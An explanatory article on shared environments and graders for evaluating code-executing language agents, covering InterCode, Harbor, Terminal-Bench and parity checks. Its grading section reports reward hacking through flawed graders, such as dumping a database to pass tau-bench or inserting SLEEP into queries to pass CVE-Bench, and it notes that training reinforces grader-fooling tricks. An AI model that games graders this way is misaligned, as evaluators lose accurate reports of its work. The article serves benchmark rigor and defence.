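# Shared interactive environments for evaluating language agents that execute code

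## What an interactive environment is and why researchers share one

A language agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act over many steps. Many language agents act by running code, for example to enter commands in a Linux system, query a database, or edit and test software. Researchers evaluate such an agent by giving it a task in a working computer environment and grading what it does. Building an environment takes a lot of engineering, and scores from different environments are hard to compare, so research groups increasingly use the same ones.

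### The parts of an evaluation

An agent might receive the instruction "Move every file ending in .log from /data to /archive, then list what /archive contains." The folder /data holds two log files, a text file, and a subfolder containing a third log file. The folder /archive does not exist yet.

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness (or, in many papers, the "scaffold"), sends the instruction to the model, extracts the command from the reply, runs it, and adds the output to the next prompt. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, also counts memory, permission limits and checking tools as parts of the harness. Because the harness affects how well the agent does, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, treats any agent score as a score for the model and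 harness together.

The environment is the computer system on which the commands take effect: its files, programs, services and starting state. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates several layers of what people casually call "the terminal". The terminal itself only carries text in and out, a shell interprets the commands, and a runtime supplies the files, processes and permissions on which they act. An agent can therefore do terminal work without a terminal window.

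Most of these environments run in a container, an isolated software system that a tool such as Docker builds from a written recipe. Any group with the recipe gets the same files in the same places and can start every attempt from a fresh copy. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, it normally damages only that copy.

A task consists of the instruction and a criterion for success. The grader, which may be code, a model or a person, applies the criterion and produces a score. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every command and output. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. Similarly, an agent in the file task could print three file names without moving anything,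 and a grader that read only the printed text would pass it.

The words "environment" and "task" do not have settled meanings. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, point out that in traditional reinforcement learning (training by reward) the "environment" includes the reward function, and a "task" is one starting state. Some people who build environments for language models use "environment" for a single container with one task, and others use it for a whole collection. For evaluation, it helps to distinguish the grader from the environment, since a container can work perfectly while the grader marks correct answers as wrong.

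### One written answer or many steps

The best-known coding benchmarks of the early 2020s were static. HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, give the model a description, collect one program, and check its output with unit tests. The code runs only after the model has finished, and the model never receives the result.

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), which set out to standardize the interactive alternative, criticizes this arrangement on several grounds. A typo can ruin an answer because the model has no chance to fix it. The model also writes its code without any contact with the system that will run it, and a person has little room to step in.

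In the file task, a sensible one-shot answer is `mv /data/*.log /archive/`. It fails because /archive does not exist, and even if the folder existed, the command would miss the log file in the subfolder. A competent administrator might well type the same command first, read the error message, and fix it within a minute. A static test scores the command as a failure, so its results don't distinguish a model that would have recovered from one that would not.

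In an interactive evaluation, the agent runs a command, receives the output, and uses it to choose the next command. Bin and colleagues consider work interactive if it meets three conditions: the agent makes progress mainly through commands, their output shapes its later actions, and removing the terminal would change what the agent does. These conditions exclude a program that writes one patch and stops.

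Static tests take fewer resources to run than interactive ones, and a failure is easy to trace to a single answer. In an interactive task with many steps, an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Agents also find solutions that the task's author did not foresee. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem that its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved through a loophole in the airline's policy. The solution served the user better than the expected one, but the grader marked it as a failure.

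### InterCode and its formal model

By 2023 several groups had built systems that executed code and used the feedback, but each had its own compiler, execution environment, kind of feedback, and assumptions about what a human would contribute. If one method improves on its baseline with error messages from a Python interpreter, and another improves on a different baseline with human comments, nobody can tell which method is better or how much of either improvement comes from interaction itself. Yang and colleagues wanted to solve this problem.

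They put three environments behind one interface: a Linux command line with 200 tasks in the shell language Bash, a database with 1,034 tasks in the query language SQL, and a Python interpreter with 117 tasks. They converted all the tasks from existing static datasets. They borrowed the interface from Gym, a 2016 OpenAI library that had already given reinforcement learning environments a common interface. The function `reset` restores the environment to its starting state, and `step` carries out an action and returns what happened.

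Underneath lies a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step in a system of which it sees only part. Yang and colleagues write it as (*U*, *S*, *A*, *O*, *T*, *R*):

- *U* is the set of possible instructions in natural language. Each task supplies one of them, *u*.
- *S* is the set of states. A state is everything that is true of the container at one moment, including files the agent has never opened.
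- *A* is the set of actions: any code the agent may issue, plus the special word "submit".
- *O* is the set of observations, the output that comes back after an action.
- *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* is the transition function, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state. Nobody writes this function out. The operating system computes it by executing the command.
- *R*: *S* × *A* → [0, 1] is the reward function, in other words the grader. A reward of 1 means that the agent completed the task.

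"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A command that downloads a page from the live internet can violate this assumption, because the result also depends on something outside the container. This is one good reason to keep a shared environment closed.

In the file task, the attempt starts in state *s*₀, and each action *a*ₜ leads to a state *s*ₜ₊₁ and an observation *o*ₜ₊₁.

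| *t* | Action *a*ₜ | Observation *o*ₜ₊₁ | Change of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `ls /data` | app.log, db.log, notes.txt, old | none |
| 1 | `find /data -name "*.log"` | three paths, one of them /data/old/err.log | none |
| 2 | `find /data -name "*.log" -exec mv -t /archive {} +` | error: no directory /archive | none |
| 3 | `mkdir /archive`, then the previous command again | empty | new folder, three files moved |
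| 4 | `ls /archive` | app.log, db.log, err.log | none |
| 5 | submit | the attempt ends | none |

The file err.log is part of the state from the beginning, but the first observation shows only the folder that contains it. This makes the environment "partially observable" and is why the second command is worth a turn. At "submit", the grader computes *r* = *R*(*s*₅, submit). In InterCode's Bash environment, it compares the changed files and the last output with those of a known correct command, and gives 1 for a complete match and a fraction for a partial one. The success rate that Yang and colleagues report counts only the tasks with *r* = 1.

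### What ten turns added in 2023

With the environments in place, Yang and colleagues could run the same models on the same tasks with and without interaction. In the single-turn setting, the grader scored the model's first answer. In the other setting, which they called "Try Again", the model had up to ten turns and received the output after each one. These are the success rates, in percent, for four of the seven models:

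| Model | SQL, one turn | SQL, ten turns | Bash, one turn | Bash, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 73.7 | 34.0 | 48.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 10.5 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 46.5 |
| text-bison-001 (Google) | 11.5 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 22.5 |
| Vicuna-13B (open weights) | 2.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 | 24.5 |

These models are all long out of date, but their results still show that a static test can miss the largest difference between models. On SQL, GPT-4 trailed Google's text-bison-001 when given one turn but led every other model by more than 26 points when given ten. On Bash, GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo differed in the single-turn setting by half a point, which is one task out of 200.

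The jump on SQL, though, partly reflects models looking up table and column names. A query has to use the right names, and the single-turn prompt did not supply them, so the model had to guess. With more turns it could look them up, and 60.3% of second-turn actions contained a command that lists tables or describes one. When the team put the database's structure into both prompts, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 67.9% with one turn and 72.8% with ten, so its gain from interaction fell from 36.8 points to 4.9. They did not repeat this check with GPT-4, but most of its 64.6-point gain probably also came from finding out the database's structure. Users want models that can do this, but it is a different skill from correcting a faulty query, and the headline figure combines the two.

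The ten-turn scores are also a poor guide to what the same models would have delivered unaided. After every turn, the model saw its reward in the prompt, with an explanation that a number closer to 1 meant a command closer to the correct answer. An agent in real use gets no such number. The loop stopped as soon as the grader awarded a reward of 1, so the model never had to judge whether it had finished and could not spoil a correct answer by carrying on. A task counted as solved if any of up to ten successive answers was right. Yang and colleagues chose this rule on purpose, to explore how well models correct errors from feedback.

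Two other prompting methods in the same work provide some evidence on this, because they let the agent decide when to stop. In ReAct, the model writes a thought before each action; in Plan & Solve, it writes a plan and then carries it out. On Bash, gpt-3.5-turbo succeeded on 20.5% of tasks with ReAct and 28.0% with Plan & Solve, compared with 34.5% in a single turn and 46.5% in the ten-turn "Try Again" setting. On SQL, ReAct did better than "Try Again", succeeding on 58.7% of tasks against 47.3%. The drop on Bash shows that more turns do not always help, but it does not isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because the prompts differed in other ways too (the ReAct and Plan & Solve prompts included worked examples).

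### Ranking, training and judging safety

InterCode gave researchers a common basis for comparing methods within three environments. The number of environments has since grown rapidly, and there is no common basis for working across them. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 200 new benchmarks for agents since 2024, with different task formats, environment requirements and scoring procedures. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common standard, puts the total above 300 and calls the work of connecting to each one an "integration tax".

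Researchers share environments in large part because it reduces the amount of software they have to write. If every agent needs its own connection to every benchmark, *m* benchmarks and *n* agents require *m* × *n* connections. With a common format, each benchmark and each agent needs only one, for a total of *m* + *n*. Harbor, the framework that Shi and colleagues extended, supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks in May 2026. For 80 benchmarks, a common format reduces the number of connections from 1,760 to 102.

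People use these environments for different purposes. The most familiar is ranking models or harnesses by how well they do on the same tasks under the same conditions. A ranking can still be valid even if the tasks are quite flawed, as long as the flaws affect every agent alike.

Training is a larger market for environments than benchmarking. A model's scored attempts can be used to update its weights, making successful strategies more likely. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the industry, and an employee of one company that builds environments estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to one. Training also requires tasks of a particular difficulty, because common algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task and learn nothing if all of them fail or all of them pass. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of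 at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Grader errors do more damage in training than in a ranking, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including tricks that fool the grader.

Researchers cannot safely use one environment to both train and test the same model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists InterCode's Bash environment as practice material for coding agents. It reserves SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults from public code repositories, for the final test, because a benchmark cannot also be a training set. A high score on InterCode's Bash tasks would be weak evidence of general skill in a model that had trained on them.

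Finally, researchers use shared environments to judge whether a system is safe. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released its evaluation framework Inspect as open-source software. The institute uses Inspect to run many of its evaluations of frontier models, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Some safety evaluations measure dangerous capabilities such as breaking into computers (InterCode already included a few hacking puzzles). Others examine how agents behave. For example, several countries jointly tested whether agents leak sensitive information or assist in fraud.

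A score that is too low matters more in a safety test than in a ranking, because someone may conclude from it that a model cannot do a dangerous thing. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 records of test runs for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faults in tool use. Either can lower the pass rate of a model that has the ability being tested. The institute also reports, from earlier rounds of joint testing, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Two governments that test the same model with different harnesses or turn limits could therefore disagree about how dangerous it is, even though neither government's own results would reveal an error.

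## Specifying a task that any agent can attempt

A full task specification includes more than an instruction and a container. It also states what the agent may do, what it sees, how long it has, when the attempt ends and what counts as success. If the task's author leaves one of these open, each user fills the gap differently, and scores then differ for reasons that nobody wrote down.

### Starting state and instruction

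A container recipe fixes the starting state only if everything it draws on stays the same. In the first release of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in 2025, one task asked agents to download a video from YouTube. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) explains that the site kept changing its protection against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a page from Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's sponsors, the team later repaired 28 of the second release's 89 tasks, and changed external dependencies were one of the three kinds of fault. Task writers can prevent this by copying outside material into the container and pinning the version of every package, though the task's software then gradually falls behind what people currently use.

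Task authors also choose how many tasks share one starting state. InterCode's 200 Bash tasks run on four file systems, so a new task needs little setup. Harbor gives each task its own environment, which takes more work but lets one task use a database and another a compiler. A container can be running before its database is ready, so an author can give Harbor a command that checks the service repeatedly until it responds.

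The instruction involves a trade-off between realism and fairness. Real users write short, vague requests, but a grader needs something definite to check. When Yang and colleagues built InterCode's Bash tasks from an older collection of commands and descriptions, they had to add specific file names and paths because the originals did not refer to any actual file system. The file task from the previous section is still ambiguous. "Move every file ending in .log from /data" may or may not include the log file in the subfolder, and a grader that accepts only one reading fails every agent that chose the other. Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* asks task writers to state the goal, the constraints, the files to change and where the output should go. However, an instruction that gives every step leaves the agent little to work out.

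### What the agent may do

The simplest option is to give the agent only a shell. Terminus-2, the reference harness that comes with Harbor, gives the model a single tool, a session in tmux (a program that keeps a terminal open between commands). Harbor's developers point out that because the model sends keystrokes, it can navigate a menu, use a text editor or open a second shell. A harness that runs one command at a time and waits for it to finish would hang if a program waited for a keypress.

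When every model uses the same shell-only harness, none gains an advantage from a better file editor. However, most people use agents with richer tools, such as image viewing and web search, and a shell-only score may be a poor guide to how a model performs with them. In tests on 82 hard tasks, Shi and colleagues found that Terminus-2 ran out of time more often than the native harnesses, which model developers supply. They attribute part of the gap to its lack of image and web tools, and they warn against blaming every failure on the model.

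Task authors can also supply tools by listing servers in Harbor's configuration file. These servers use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, so any harness that supports the standard can use the same tools. This works well for a task that needs, say, a company's calendar, but it excludes harnesses that don't support the standard.

### What the agent sees

Showing the model a command's full output is the most faithful option, but the output quickly becomes too long. A search of the whole disk for log files can print thousands of lines, which all stay in the prompt for the rest of the attempt. Truncating the output saves space but may remove the line that contains the error. Many programs print their error messages at the end, so a harness that keeps only the beginning loses them. Keeping only the end may lose the first error, which caused the others.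 Terminus-2 lets the model scroll through earlier output, but this takes extra turns.

In a long attempt, even truncated output eventually fills the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When fewer than 8,000 tokens (word fragments) remain free, Terminus-2 pauses and has the model summarize the work so far. In a second call, the model receives only the summary and writes questions about anything that seems to be missing. In a third call, it answers those questions using the full history. The attempt then continues with the summary, questions and answers in place of the original conversation.

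From that point on, the agent relies partly on its own paraphrase of what it saw. By default, Harbor stores the whole attempt as one continuous record, and a reader cannot recover from it the conversation the model received. The `linear_history` setting splits the record at each summary and preserves the exact text. A researcher who wants to know why an agent ignored an early warning needs the split record, because the summary may have omitted the warning.

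### Inside or outside the container

Harbor's documentation page *Agents* describes two ways to run the harness, inside the container or outside it. An installed agent runs inside the container as an ordinary program and brings its own tools. Most agents in Harbor work this way, largely because companies already distribute them as command-line programs, so the evaluation tests the same program that customers use.

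An installed agent shares the container's processor, memory and software with the task, so if it breaks the system's copy of Python, it may break itself. It also has to contact its model over the network from inside the container, which rules out a completely closed environment. An external agent, such as Terminus-2, avoids both problems by running as a separate process and only sending commands into the container. The model can then work on a machine with no internet connection. But someone has to write the connection between the harness and the container, and a commercial agent designed to run on the user's own machine may not allow it.

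### Limits and the end of an attempt

A time limit is easy to understand, but how much an agent can do within it depends on the speed of the machine and of the model's servers. On the 82 hard tasks, 453 of 1,476 attempts ended in a timeout with no answer, and such a result does not show whether the agent was lost or nearly finished. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the developers ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than the tasks needed, and then chose settings that no longer affected the scores. Every task now has a limit of eight hours, which frontier models rarely or never reach. A generous limit also means that an agent that takes seven hours gets the same score as one that takes ten minutes, although users care about the difference.

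A limit on turns does not depend on the machine, but it affects agents differently depending on how they work. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had almost the same pass rate (34.4% and 33.8%), but Sol took more actions and used about half as many tokens. A strict turn limit would therefore have hurt Sol first, while a strict token limit would have hurt Fable 5 first. Terminus-2's default limit of one million turns is effectively no limit.

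Removing one limit tends to expose another. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, most of the remaining errors come from models that refuse the task or exceed their maximum output length. Of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 5 had particular trouble with the output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has also given agents their time limit. Knowing the limit can help an agent stop exploring in time to save a partial result. The limit written into a task is a default that evaluators can multiply with a single setting in Harbor, so they should state whether they did when they publish a score.

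The agent normally decides when it has finished, by issuing "submit" in InterCode or by exiting its program in Harbor. The task author must decide what happens after a timeout. Grading what the agent left behind gives credit for a finished file, but it can also reward an agent that happened to be in a good state when time ran out. For longer work, Harbor lets authors divide a task into steps, each with its own instruction and tests, so the result shows how far an agent got before it failed.

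### From InterCode's three parts to Harbor's four

InterCode divides a benchmark into a container recipe, data and a reward function. The data need only two fields for each task: `query`, which holds the instruction, and `gold`, which holds a correct answer or a command that produces one. Harbor divides each task into an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution, which the developers call the "oracle" solution. The two schemes cover much the same ground but assign it differently:

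| | InterCode | Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | one recipe for many tasks | a folder for each task |
| Instruction | the field `query` | the file `instruction.md` |
| Reference solution | the field `gold` | the script `solve.sh` |
| Grading | one reward function for many tasks | a test script for each task |
| Time and turn limits | chosen for each experiment | time limit in `task.toml`, turn limit in the harness |

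The most important difference is in the grading. InterCode's comparison with a gold command makes it easy to turn an existing dataset into an interactive one, and Yang and colleagues defined each of their environments in under 200 lines of code. But only the gold command's effects count as correct. In the file task, an agent that moves all the right files but leaves a scratch file behind cannot receive the full reward, because it has made an extra change.

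Harbor's tests do not need to refer to the reference solution. The task author writes a script that checks whatever matters for the task and can ignore the scratch file. This takes more work, and each new script is another chance to make a mistake.

Both groups check their graders by running the reference solution as if it were an agent and expecting a perfect score. In InterCode, this confirms that the gold command runs and that the reward function works, but not that the gold command does what the instruction asks, because a wrong gold command still matches itself. In Harbor, the same error usually shows up as a conflict between the solution and the tests, unless the author put the same misreading into both. Before accepting a task, Terminal-Bench's developers also run a strong agent and an agent that tries to cheat.

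Harbor's format grew out of the same team's format for the first Terminal-Bench. The team wrote some of its rules in response to specific accidents, which Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* lists. In the old format, the files for building the container were in the same folder as the tests, and task authors sometimes copied the tests into the container by mistake. Harbor keeps the two in separate folders. Terminal-Bench's own code also turned the test output into a score, so a task could not be graded without Terminal-Bench. In Harbor, the task's own script produces the score.

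### A small task, file by file

Here is the file task in Harbor's format, following Harbor's *Task Structure*. The first file is `instruction.md`:

```
Move every file whose name ends in .log, anywhere under /data,
into /archive. Then write the names of the files in /archive to
/app/list.txt, one per line, in alphabetical order.
You have 5 minutes.
```

The revised wording says "anywhere under /data" to make clear that the subfolder is included. It also requires the agent to write its list to a file, because the test script inspects the container and has no general way to read the agent's final message.

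The file `task.toml` holds the configuration:

```
schema_version = "1.1"

[task]
name = "example/archive-logs"

[agent]
timeout_sec = 300.0

[verifier]
timeout_sec = 60.0

[environment]
build_timeout_sec = 600.0
cpus = 1
memory_mb = 2048
storage_mb = 10240
allow_internet = true
```

The agent has five minutes and the grader ("verifier") has one. The task itself needs no internet access, but an installed agent needs it to reach its model.

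The file `environment/Dockerfile` creates the starting state:

```
FROM ubuntu:24.04
WORKDIR /app
RUN mkdir -p /data/old \
 && echo "app started" > /data/app.log \
 && echo "db started" > /data/db.log \
 && echo "disk full" > /data/old/err.log \
 && echo "call Anna" > /data/notes.txt
```

The recipe deliberately does not create /archive. Discovering that the folder is missing is part of the task.

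The reference solution, `solution/solve.sh`, takes three commands:

```
#!/bin/bash
set -e
mkdir -p /archive
find /data -name "*.log" -exec mv -t /archive {} +
ls /archive > /app/list.txt
```

The last file is the grader, `tests/test.sh`:

```
#!/bin/bash
pass=1

# The three files have arrived with their contents intact
[ "$(cat /archive/app.log)" = "app started" ] || pass=0
[ "$(cat /archive/db.log)" = "db started" ] || pass=0
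[ "$(cat /archive/err.log)" = "disk full" ] || pass=0

# No log file remains in /data, and notes.txt is untouched
[ -z "$(find /data -name '*.log')" ] || pass=0
[ "$(cat /data/notes.txt)" = "call Anna" ] || pass=0

# The list is correct
[ "$(cat /app/list.txt)" = "$(printf 'app.log\ndb.log\nerr.log')" ] || pass=0

echo $pass > /logs/verifier/reward.txt
```

Each check excludes a different wrong result. An agent that creates three empty files with the right names fails the first group. An agent that copies the files without removing the originals, or moves everything in /data, fails the second. The last line writes 1 or 0 to the file Harbor reads for the score. An author who wants several measurements, such as accuracy and running time, can write them to `reward.json` instead.

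Harbor copies the solution into the container only when it runs the reference solution, and it adds the tests at run time. Since May 2026, task authors have also been able to run the tests in a separate container by listing the files that Harbor should copy across, in this case /archive, /data and /app/list.txt (Harbor, 2026, *Verify Harbor tasks in a separate sandbox*). The developers recommend this arrangement and plan to make it the default. Because the grader has access only to the copied files, a test that checks whether a web server is still running has to stay in the original container.

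### Adapters and parity experiments

Most benchmarks already exist in another format. A Harbor adapter is a Python program that reads a benchmark's original data and writes a folder like the one above for each task. Some of the benchmarks that Shi and colleagues ported were not interactive. In the ported version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the agent receives a container where it can use tools and write files while it works out the answer.

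An adapter can go wrong without an error message. It may drop a sentence of the instruction, start the agent in a different folder or give the tests less time. Harbor's developers therefore require a parity experiment, in which contributors run the same agent on the original benchmark and the ported copy and compare the scores. Both sides must use the same version of the agent, the same dated version of the model, and identical tools, prompts and limits. Contributors first try 5 to 10 tasks on each side, then complete one full run on each, and finally increase to as many as three full runs. They may not finish all three runs on one side first, because a bug found later would make those runs useless.

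If *A* is the set of scores from the original benchmark and *B* the set from the Harbor version, the two sides match when

max(*A*) ≥ min(*B*) and max(*B*) ≥ min(*A*).

The two sets of scores match if their ranges overlap. Suppose the original gives 44, 46 and 47% and the Harbor version gives 41, 43 and 45%. These match because the Harbor version's highest score, 45%, is above the original's lowest, 44%, even though the averages differ by almost three points. Scores of 45.0, 45.1 and 45.2% would not match scores of 44.6, 44.7 and 44.8%, although the averages differ by only 0.4 points.

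This rule is simple but fairly crude. With three runs on each side, a perfect adapter's scores can interleave with the original's in 20 equally likely ways. In two of those, one side's scores all lie above the other's, so a perfect adapter fails 10% of the time. Accepting a faulty adapter is the more worrying error. If scores vary from run to run according to a normal distribution, an adapter that shifts them by two standard deviations still passes nearly four times in ten. In the developers' sample entry, the average over three runs has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a single run has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points (1.3 × √3). An adapter could therefore be off by 4.5 points and still have a good chance of acceptance. More runs reduce false rejections, but they also widen both ranges and make overlap more likely, even when the adapter is faulty. A test on the difference between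 the averages would make better use of the extra runs.

When the ranges do not overlap, contributors look for the cause task by task. They fix crashes first, then read trajectories, then list the tasks that the agent solved only in the original benchmark or only in the adapted version. If the two groups are about the same size, chance is a likely explanation. If the agent solved nearly all of the listed tasks only in the original, the adapter has probably made some tasks harder or impossible.

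As a second check, contributors must show that every reference solution earns full marks in Harbor. If a benchmark has no reference solutions, they may use successful attempts from the parity runs instead. These attempts prove that an agent can pass the tests, but they cannot reveal a test that accepts wrong answers, because they were chosen because they passed.

Every adapter also goes through three reviews, first by a bot, then by a junior reviewer and then by a senior one. The reviews produced more than 10,000 comments on GitHub, but at least one serious fault got through. It was in the adapter for GAIA2, a benchmark in which events happen in a simulated world while the agent is working. When Shi and colleagues later had people inspect the hardest tasks in the collection, four were from GAIA2. These tasks looked difficult because the adapter never triggered the events the grader was waiting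 for, so every attempt ran until its time limit, whatever the agent did.

A parity experiment can easily miss a fault like this. If agents usually fail a task in the original benchmark, making it impossible hardly changes the total score. Comparing results task by task would help, but contributors only have to do that when the totals differ.

Parity experiments can require more connections than the 102 counted earlier, because each experiment needs at least one agent that runs on both the original benchmark and its Harbor version. If the original benchmark supports none of Harbor's agents, contributors have to add one to a copy of the original or rebuild the benchmark's own agent for Harbor. At worst, this adds one connection for each of the 80 benchmarks, for a total of 182, still far below the 1,760 needed without a common format.

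### How the frameworks divide the work

Harbor fixes the task and lets the user choose the model, the harness and the machines. It then starts the containers, runs the attempts in parallel and collects the scores. Its developers compare tasks to software packages that people publish, version and maintain. The tasks do not depend on Harbor, so other frameworks can run them too.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, divides an evaluation differently. A "sample" holds one problem, a "solver" produces the answer, and a "scorer" grades it. The solver can contain the whole harness, and an evaluation can include a default solver. A government that wants to repeat another's test can therefore receive the harness along with the tasks, whereas Harbor's task format leaves out the harness. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* documents a bridge between Inspect and Harbor. A Harbor task becomes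 a sample, its test script serves as the scorer, and a special solver runs the reference solution.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led by researchers at Princeton University, focuses on comparing models, harnesses and benchmarks. Its developers ran 21,730 attempts across many combinations of the three to separate the effect of each. To do this, a framework has to vary the harness while keeping the tasks and grading constant. By contrast, a laboratory that wants the best score for its own model will usually keep the harness it has tuned.

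Tasks are easier to share between these frameworks than complete evaluations are. Two groups that run the same Harbor folder, one in Harbor and the other in Inspect, start from the same files and use the same tests. Their runs can still differ in the harness, how much output it shows, and any change to the time limit, so the groups also need to exchange those settings to reproduce a score.

### Terminal-Bench and its versions

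They need to name the version of the benchmark as well. Terminal-Bench has changed a great deal in a short time, as the dates and task counts in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* and the team's own announcements show:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | first release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | harder tasks with more thorough checks; Harbor released alongside |
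| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks fixed |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | a new set of tasks in seven domains |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 19 fixed, new resource limits |

The Terminal-Bench home page still listed version 4.0 as current in late November 2026, and the older leaderboards remain online. With the same harness, Fable 5 solved 83.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 and 33.8% in version 3.0, so a Terminal-Bench score is hard to interpret without its version number.

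Small revisions can change a score. The team removed two tasks from version 3.0 because every model in the latest generation solved both in all five attempts. A model that had solved 25 of the 74 tasks, including those two, would now have solved 23 of 72. Its pass rate would fall from 33.8% to 31.9% although the model had not changed.

Since version 4.0, users have been able to tell from the version number what to do with their old results. The developers borrowed the idea from software, where a number such as 4.1.2 has three parts. If the first part changes, users have to run the agents again, because the task set or something in the agent's environment is different. If the second part changes, only the grader is different, so users can regrade their saved results. If the third part changes, they can keep their scores. In the file task, a clearer instruction would require new runs. If the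 author decided to accept the list of names in any order, regrading would be enough, provided that the files from each attempt still exist. A correction to the author's email address would not affect the scores.

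## Grading what the agent did

A grader can pass an attempt that did not do the task (a false pass) or fail one that did (a false failure). Both errors occur in widely used benchmarks and sometimes change scores by tens of points. Which error is more likely depends mostly on what the grader compares.

### Matching text

The simplest grader compares the agent's answer with a stored answer, character by character. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result, but it rejects correct answers written in a different form. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. According to Anthropic, one reason was a grader that required a number beginning 96.124991 and rejected 96.12. The score rose to 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive harness, so the rise can't be attributed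 to the grading fixes alone.

A looser grader passes any answer that contains the expected text. It accepts the number inside a full sentence, but it also accepts an answer that lists every possibility. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this fault in τ-bench (tau-bench), which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. An agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks by printing the entire database. This kind of grader also passes "not refundable" when the expected text is "refundable".

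Task authors can prevent much of this by stating the required format in the instruction, allowing a tolerance for numbers, and asking for something too specific to guess.

### Comparing files

To compare the agent's output and file changes with those of the gold command, Yang and colleagues use this formula for InterCode's Bash tasks:

*R* = 0.34 · sim(*A*, *G*) + 0.33 · (1 − erf(*d*)) + 0.33 · *c*/*m*

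- sim(*A*, *G*) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the agent's last output and the gold command's output. It compares how often each word occurs in the two texts and gives rare words more weight.
- *d* is the number of file changes that only one of the two made. A change is a path together with "added", "changed" or "deleted". The Gauss error function, erf, turns this count into a penalty: erf(0) = 0, erf(1) ≈ 0.84 and erf(2) ≈ 0.995.
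- *m* is the number of changes that both made, and *c* is the number of those that the agent made correctly. The grader checks this by comparing MD5 hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. If *m* is 0, the grader sets *c*/*m* to 1.

In the file task, three files should disappear from /data and three should appear in /archive. The formula gives these rewards:

| What the agent did | sim | *d* | *c*/*m* | *R* |
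|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the files and listed them | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Did the same but left a scratch file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Printed the right list without moving anything | 1 | 6 | set to 1 | 0.67 |
| Did nothing | 0 | 6 | set to 1 | 0.33 |

The agent that finished the job but did not clean up scores barely more than the one that only printed the names. The weights are arbitrary, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and the penalty for file changes nearly reaches its maximum after the first mistake. If a task only requires answering a question, such as how many files a folder holds, the gold command changes no files, so an agent that does nothing scores 0.66.

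These partial rewards did not count toward the published success rates, but the model saw them during the "Try Again" runs. On a question-only task, a useless command that changed no files still received a reward of at least 0.66, which made it look nearly right.

The formula can also pass a wrong answer. Because the similarity measure ignores word order, an agent that lists files in the wrong order can earn the full reward even if the instruction asked for them sorted by size. Yang and colleagues say that full marks require an exact match of the output, which is stricter than their formula.

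Other graders of this type check for a sign of success rather than success itself. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One kind of attack tests guesses about a database's contents by making the database pause when a guess is right. To detect this attack, the grader searched the database log for SLEEP, the command that causes the pause, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. According to Zhu and colleagues, this flaw raised scores by 32.5 percentage points.

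A state grader can also go out of date. OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, locates parts of live web pages by their position or label in the page's code. The websites changed, and 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section stopped working. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 points. Since 13 of 46 is 28%, that estimate is right only if the agent did all 13 broken tasks correctly.

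### Comparing database records

InterCode's SQL tasks only ask questions, so the grader compares the records that the agent's last query returned (*A*) with those that the gold query returned (*G*):

*R* = |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*A* ∪ *G*| × (τ + 1)/2

The first factor, intersection over union, is the number of records in both lists divided by the number in either. The second factor uses Kendall's tau (τ) to measure how closely the shared records follow the right order. Tau is the number of pairs of shared records in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for a reversed list to 1 for a perfectly ordered one, and the formula rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

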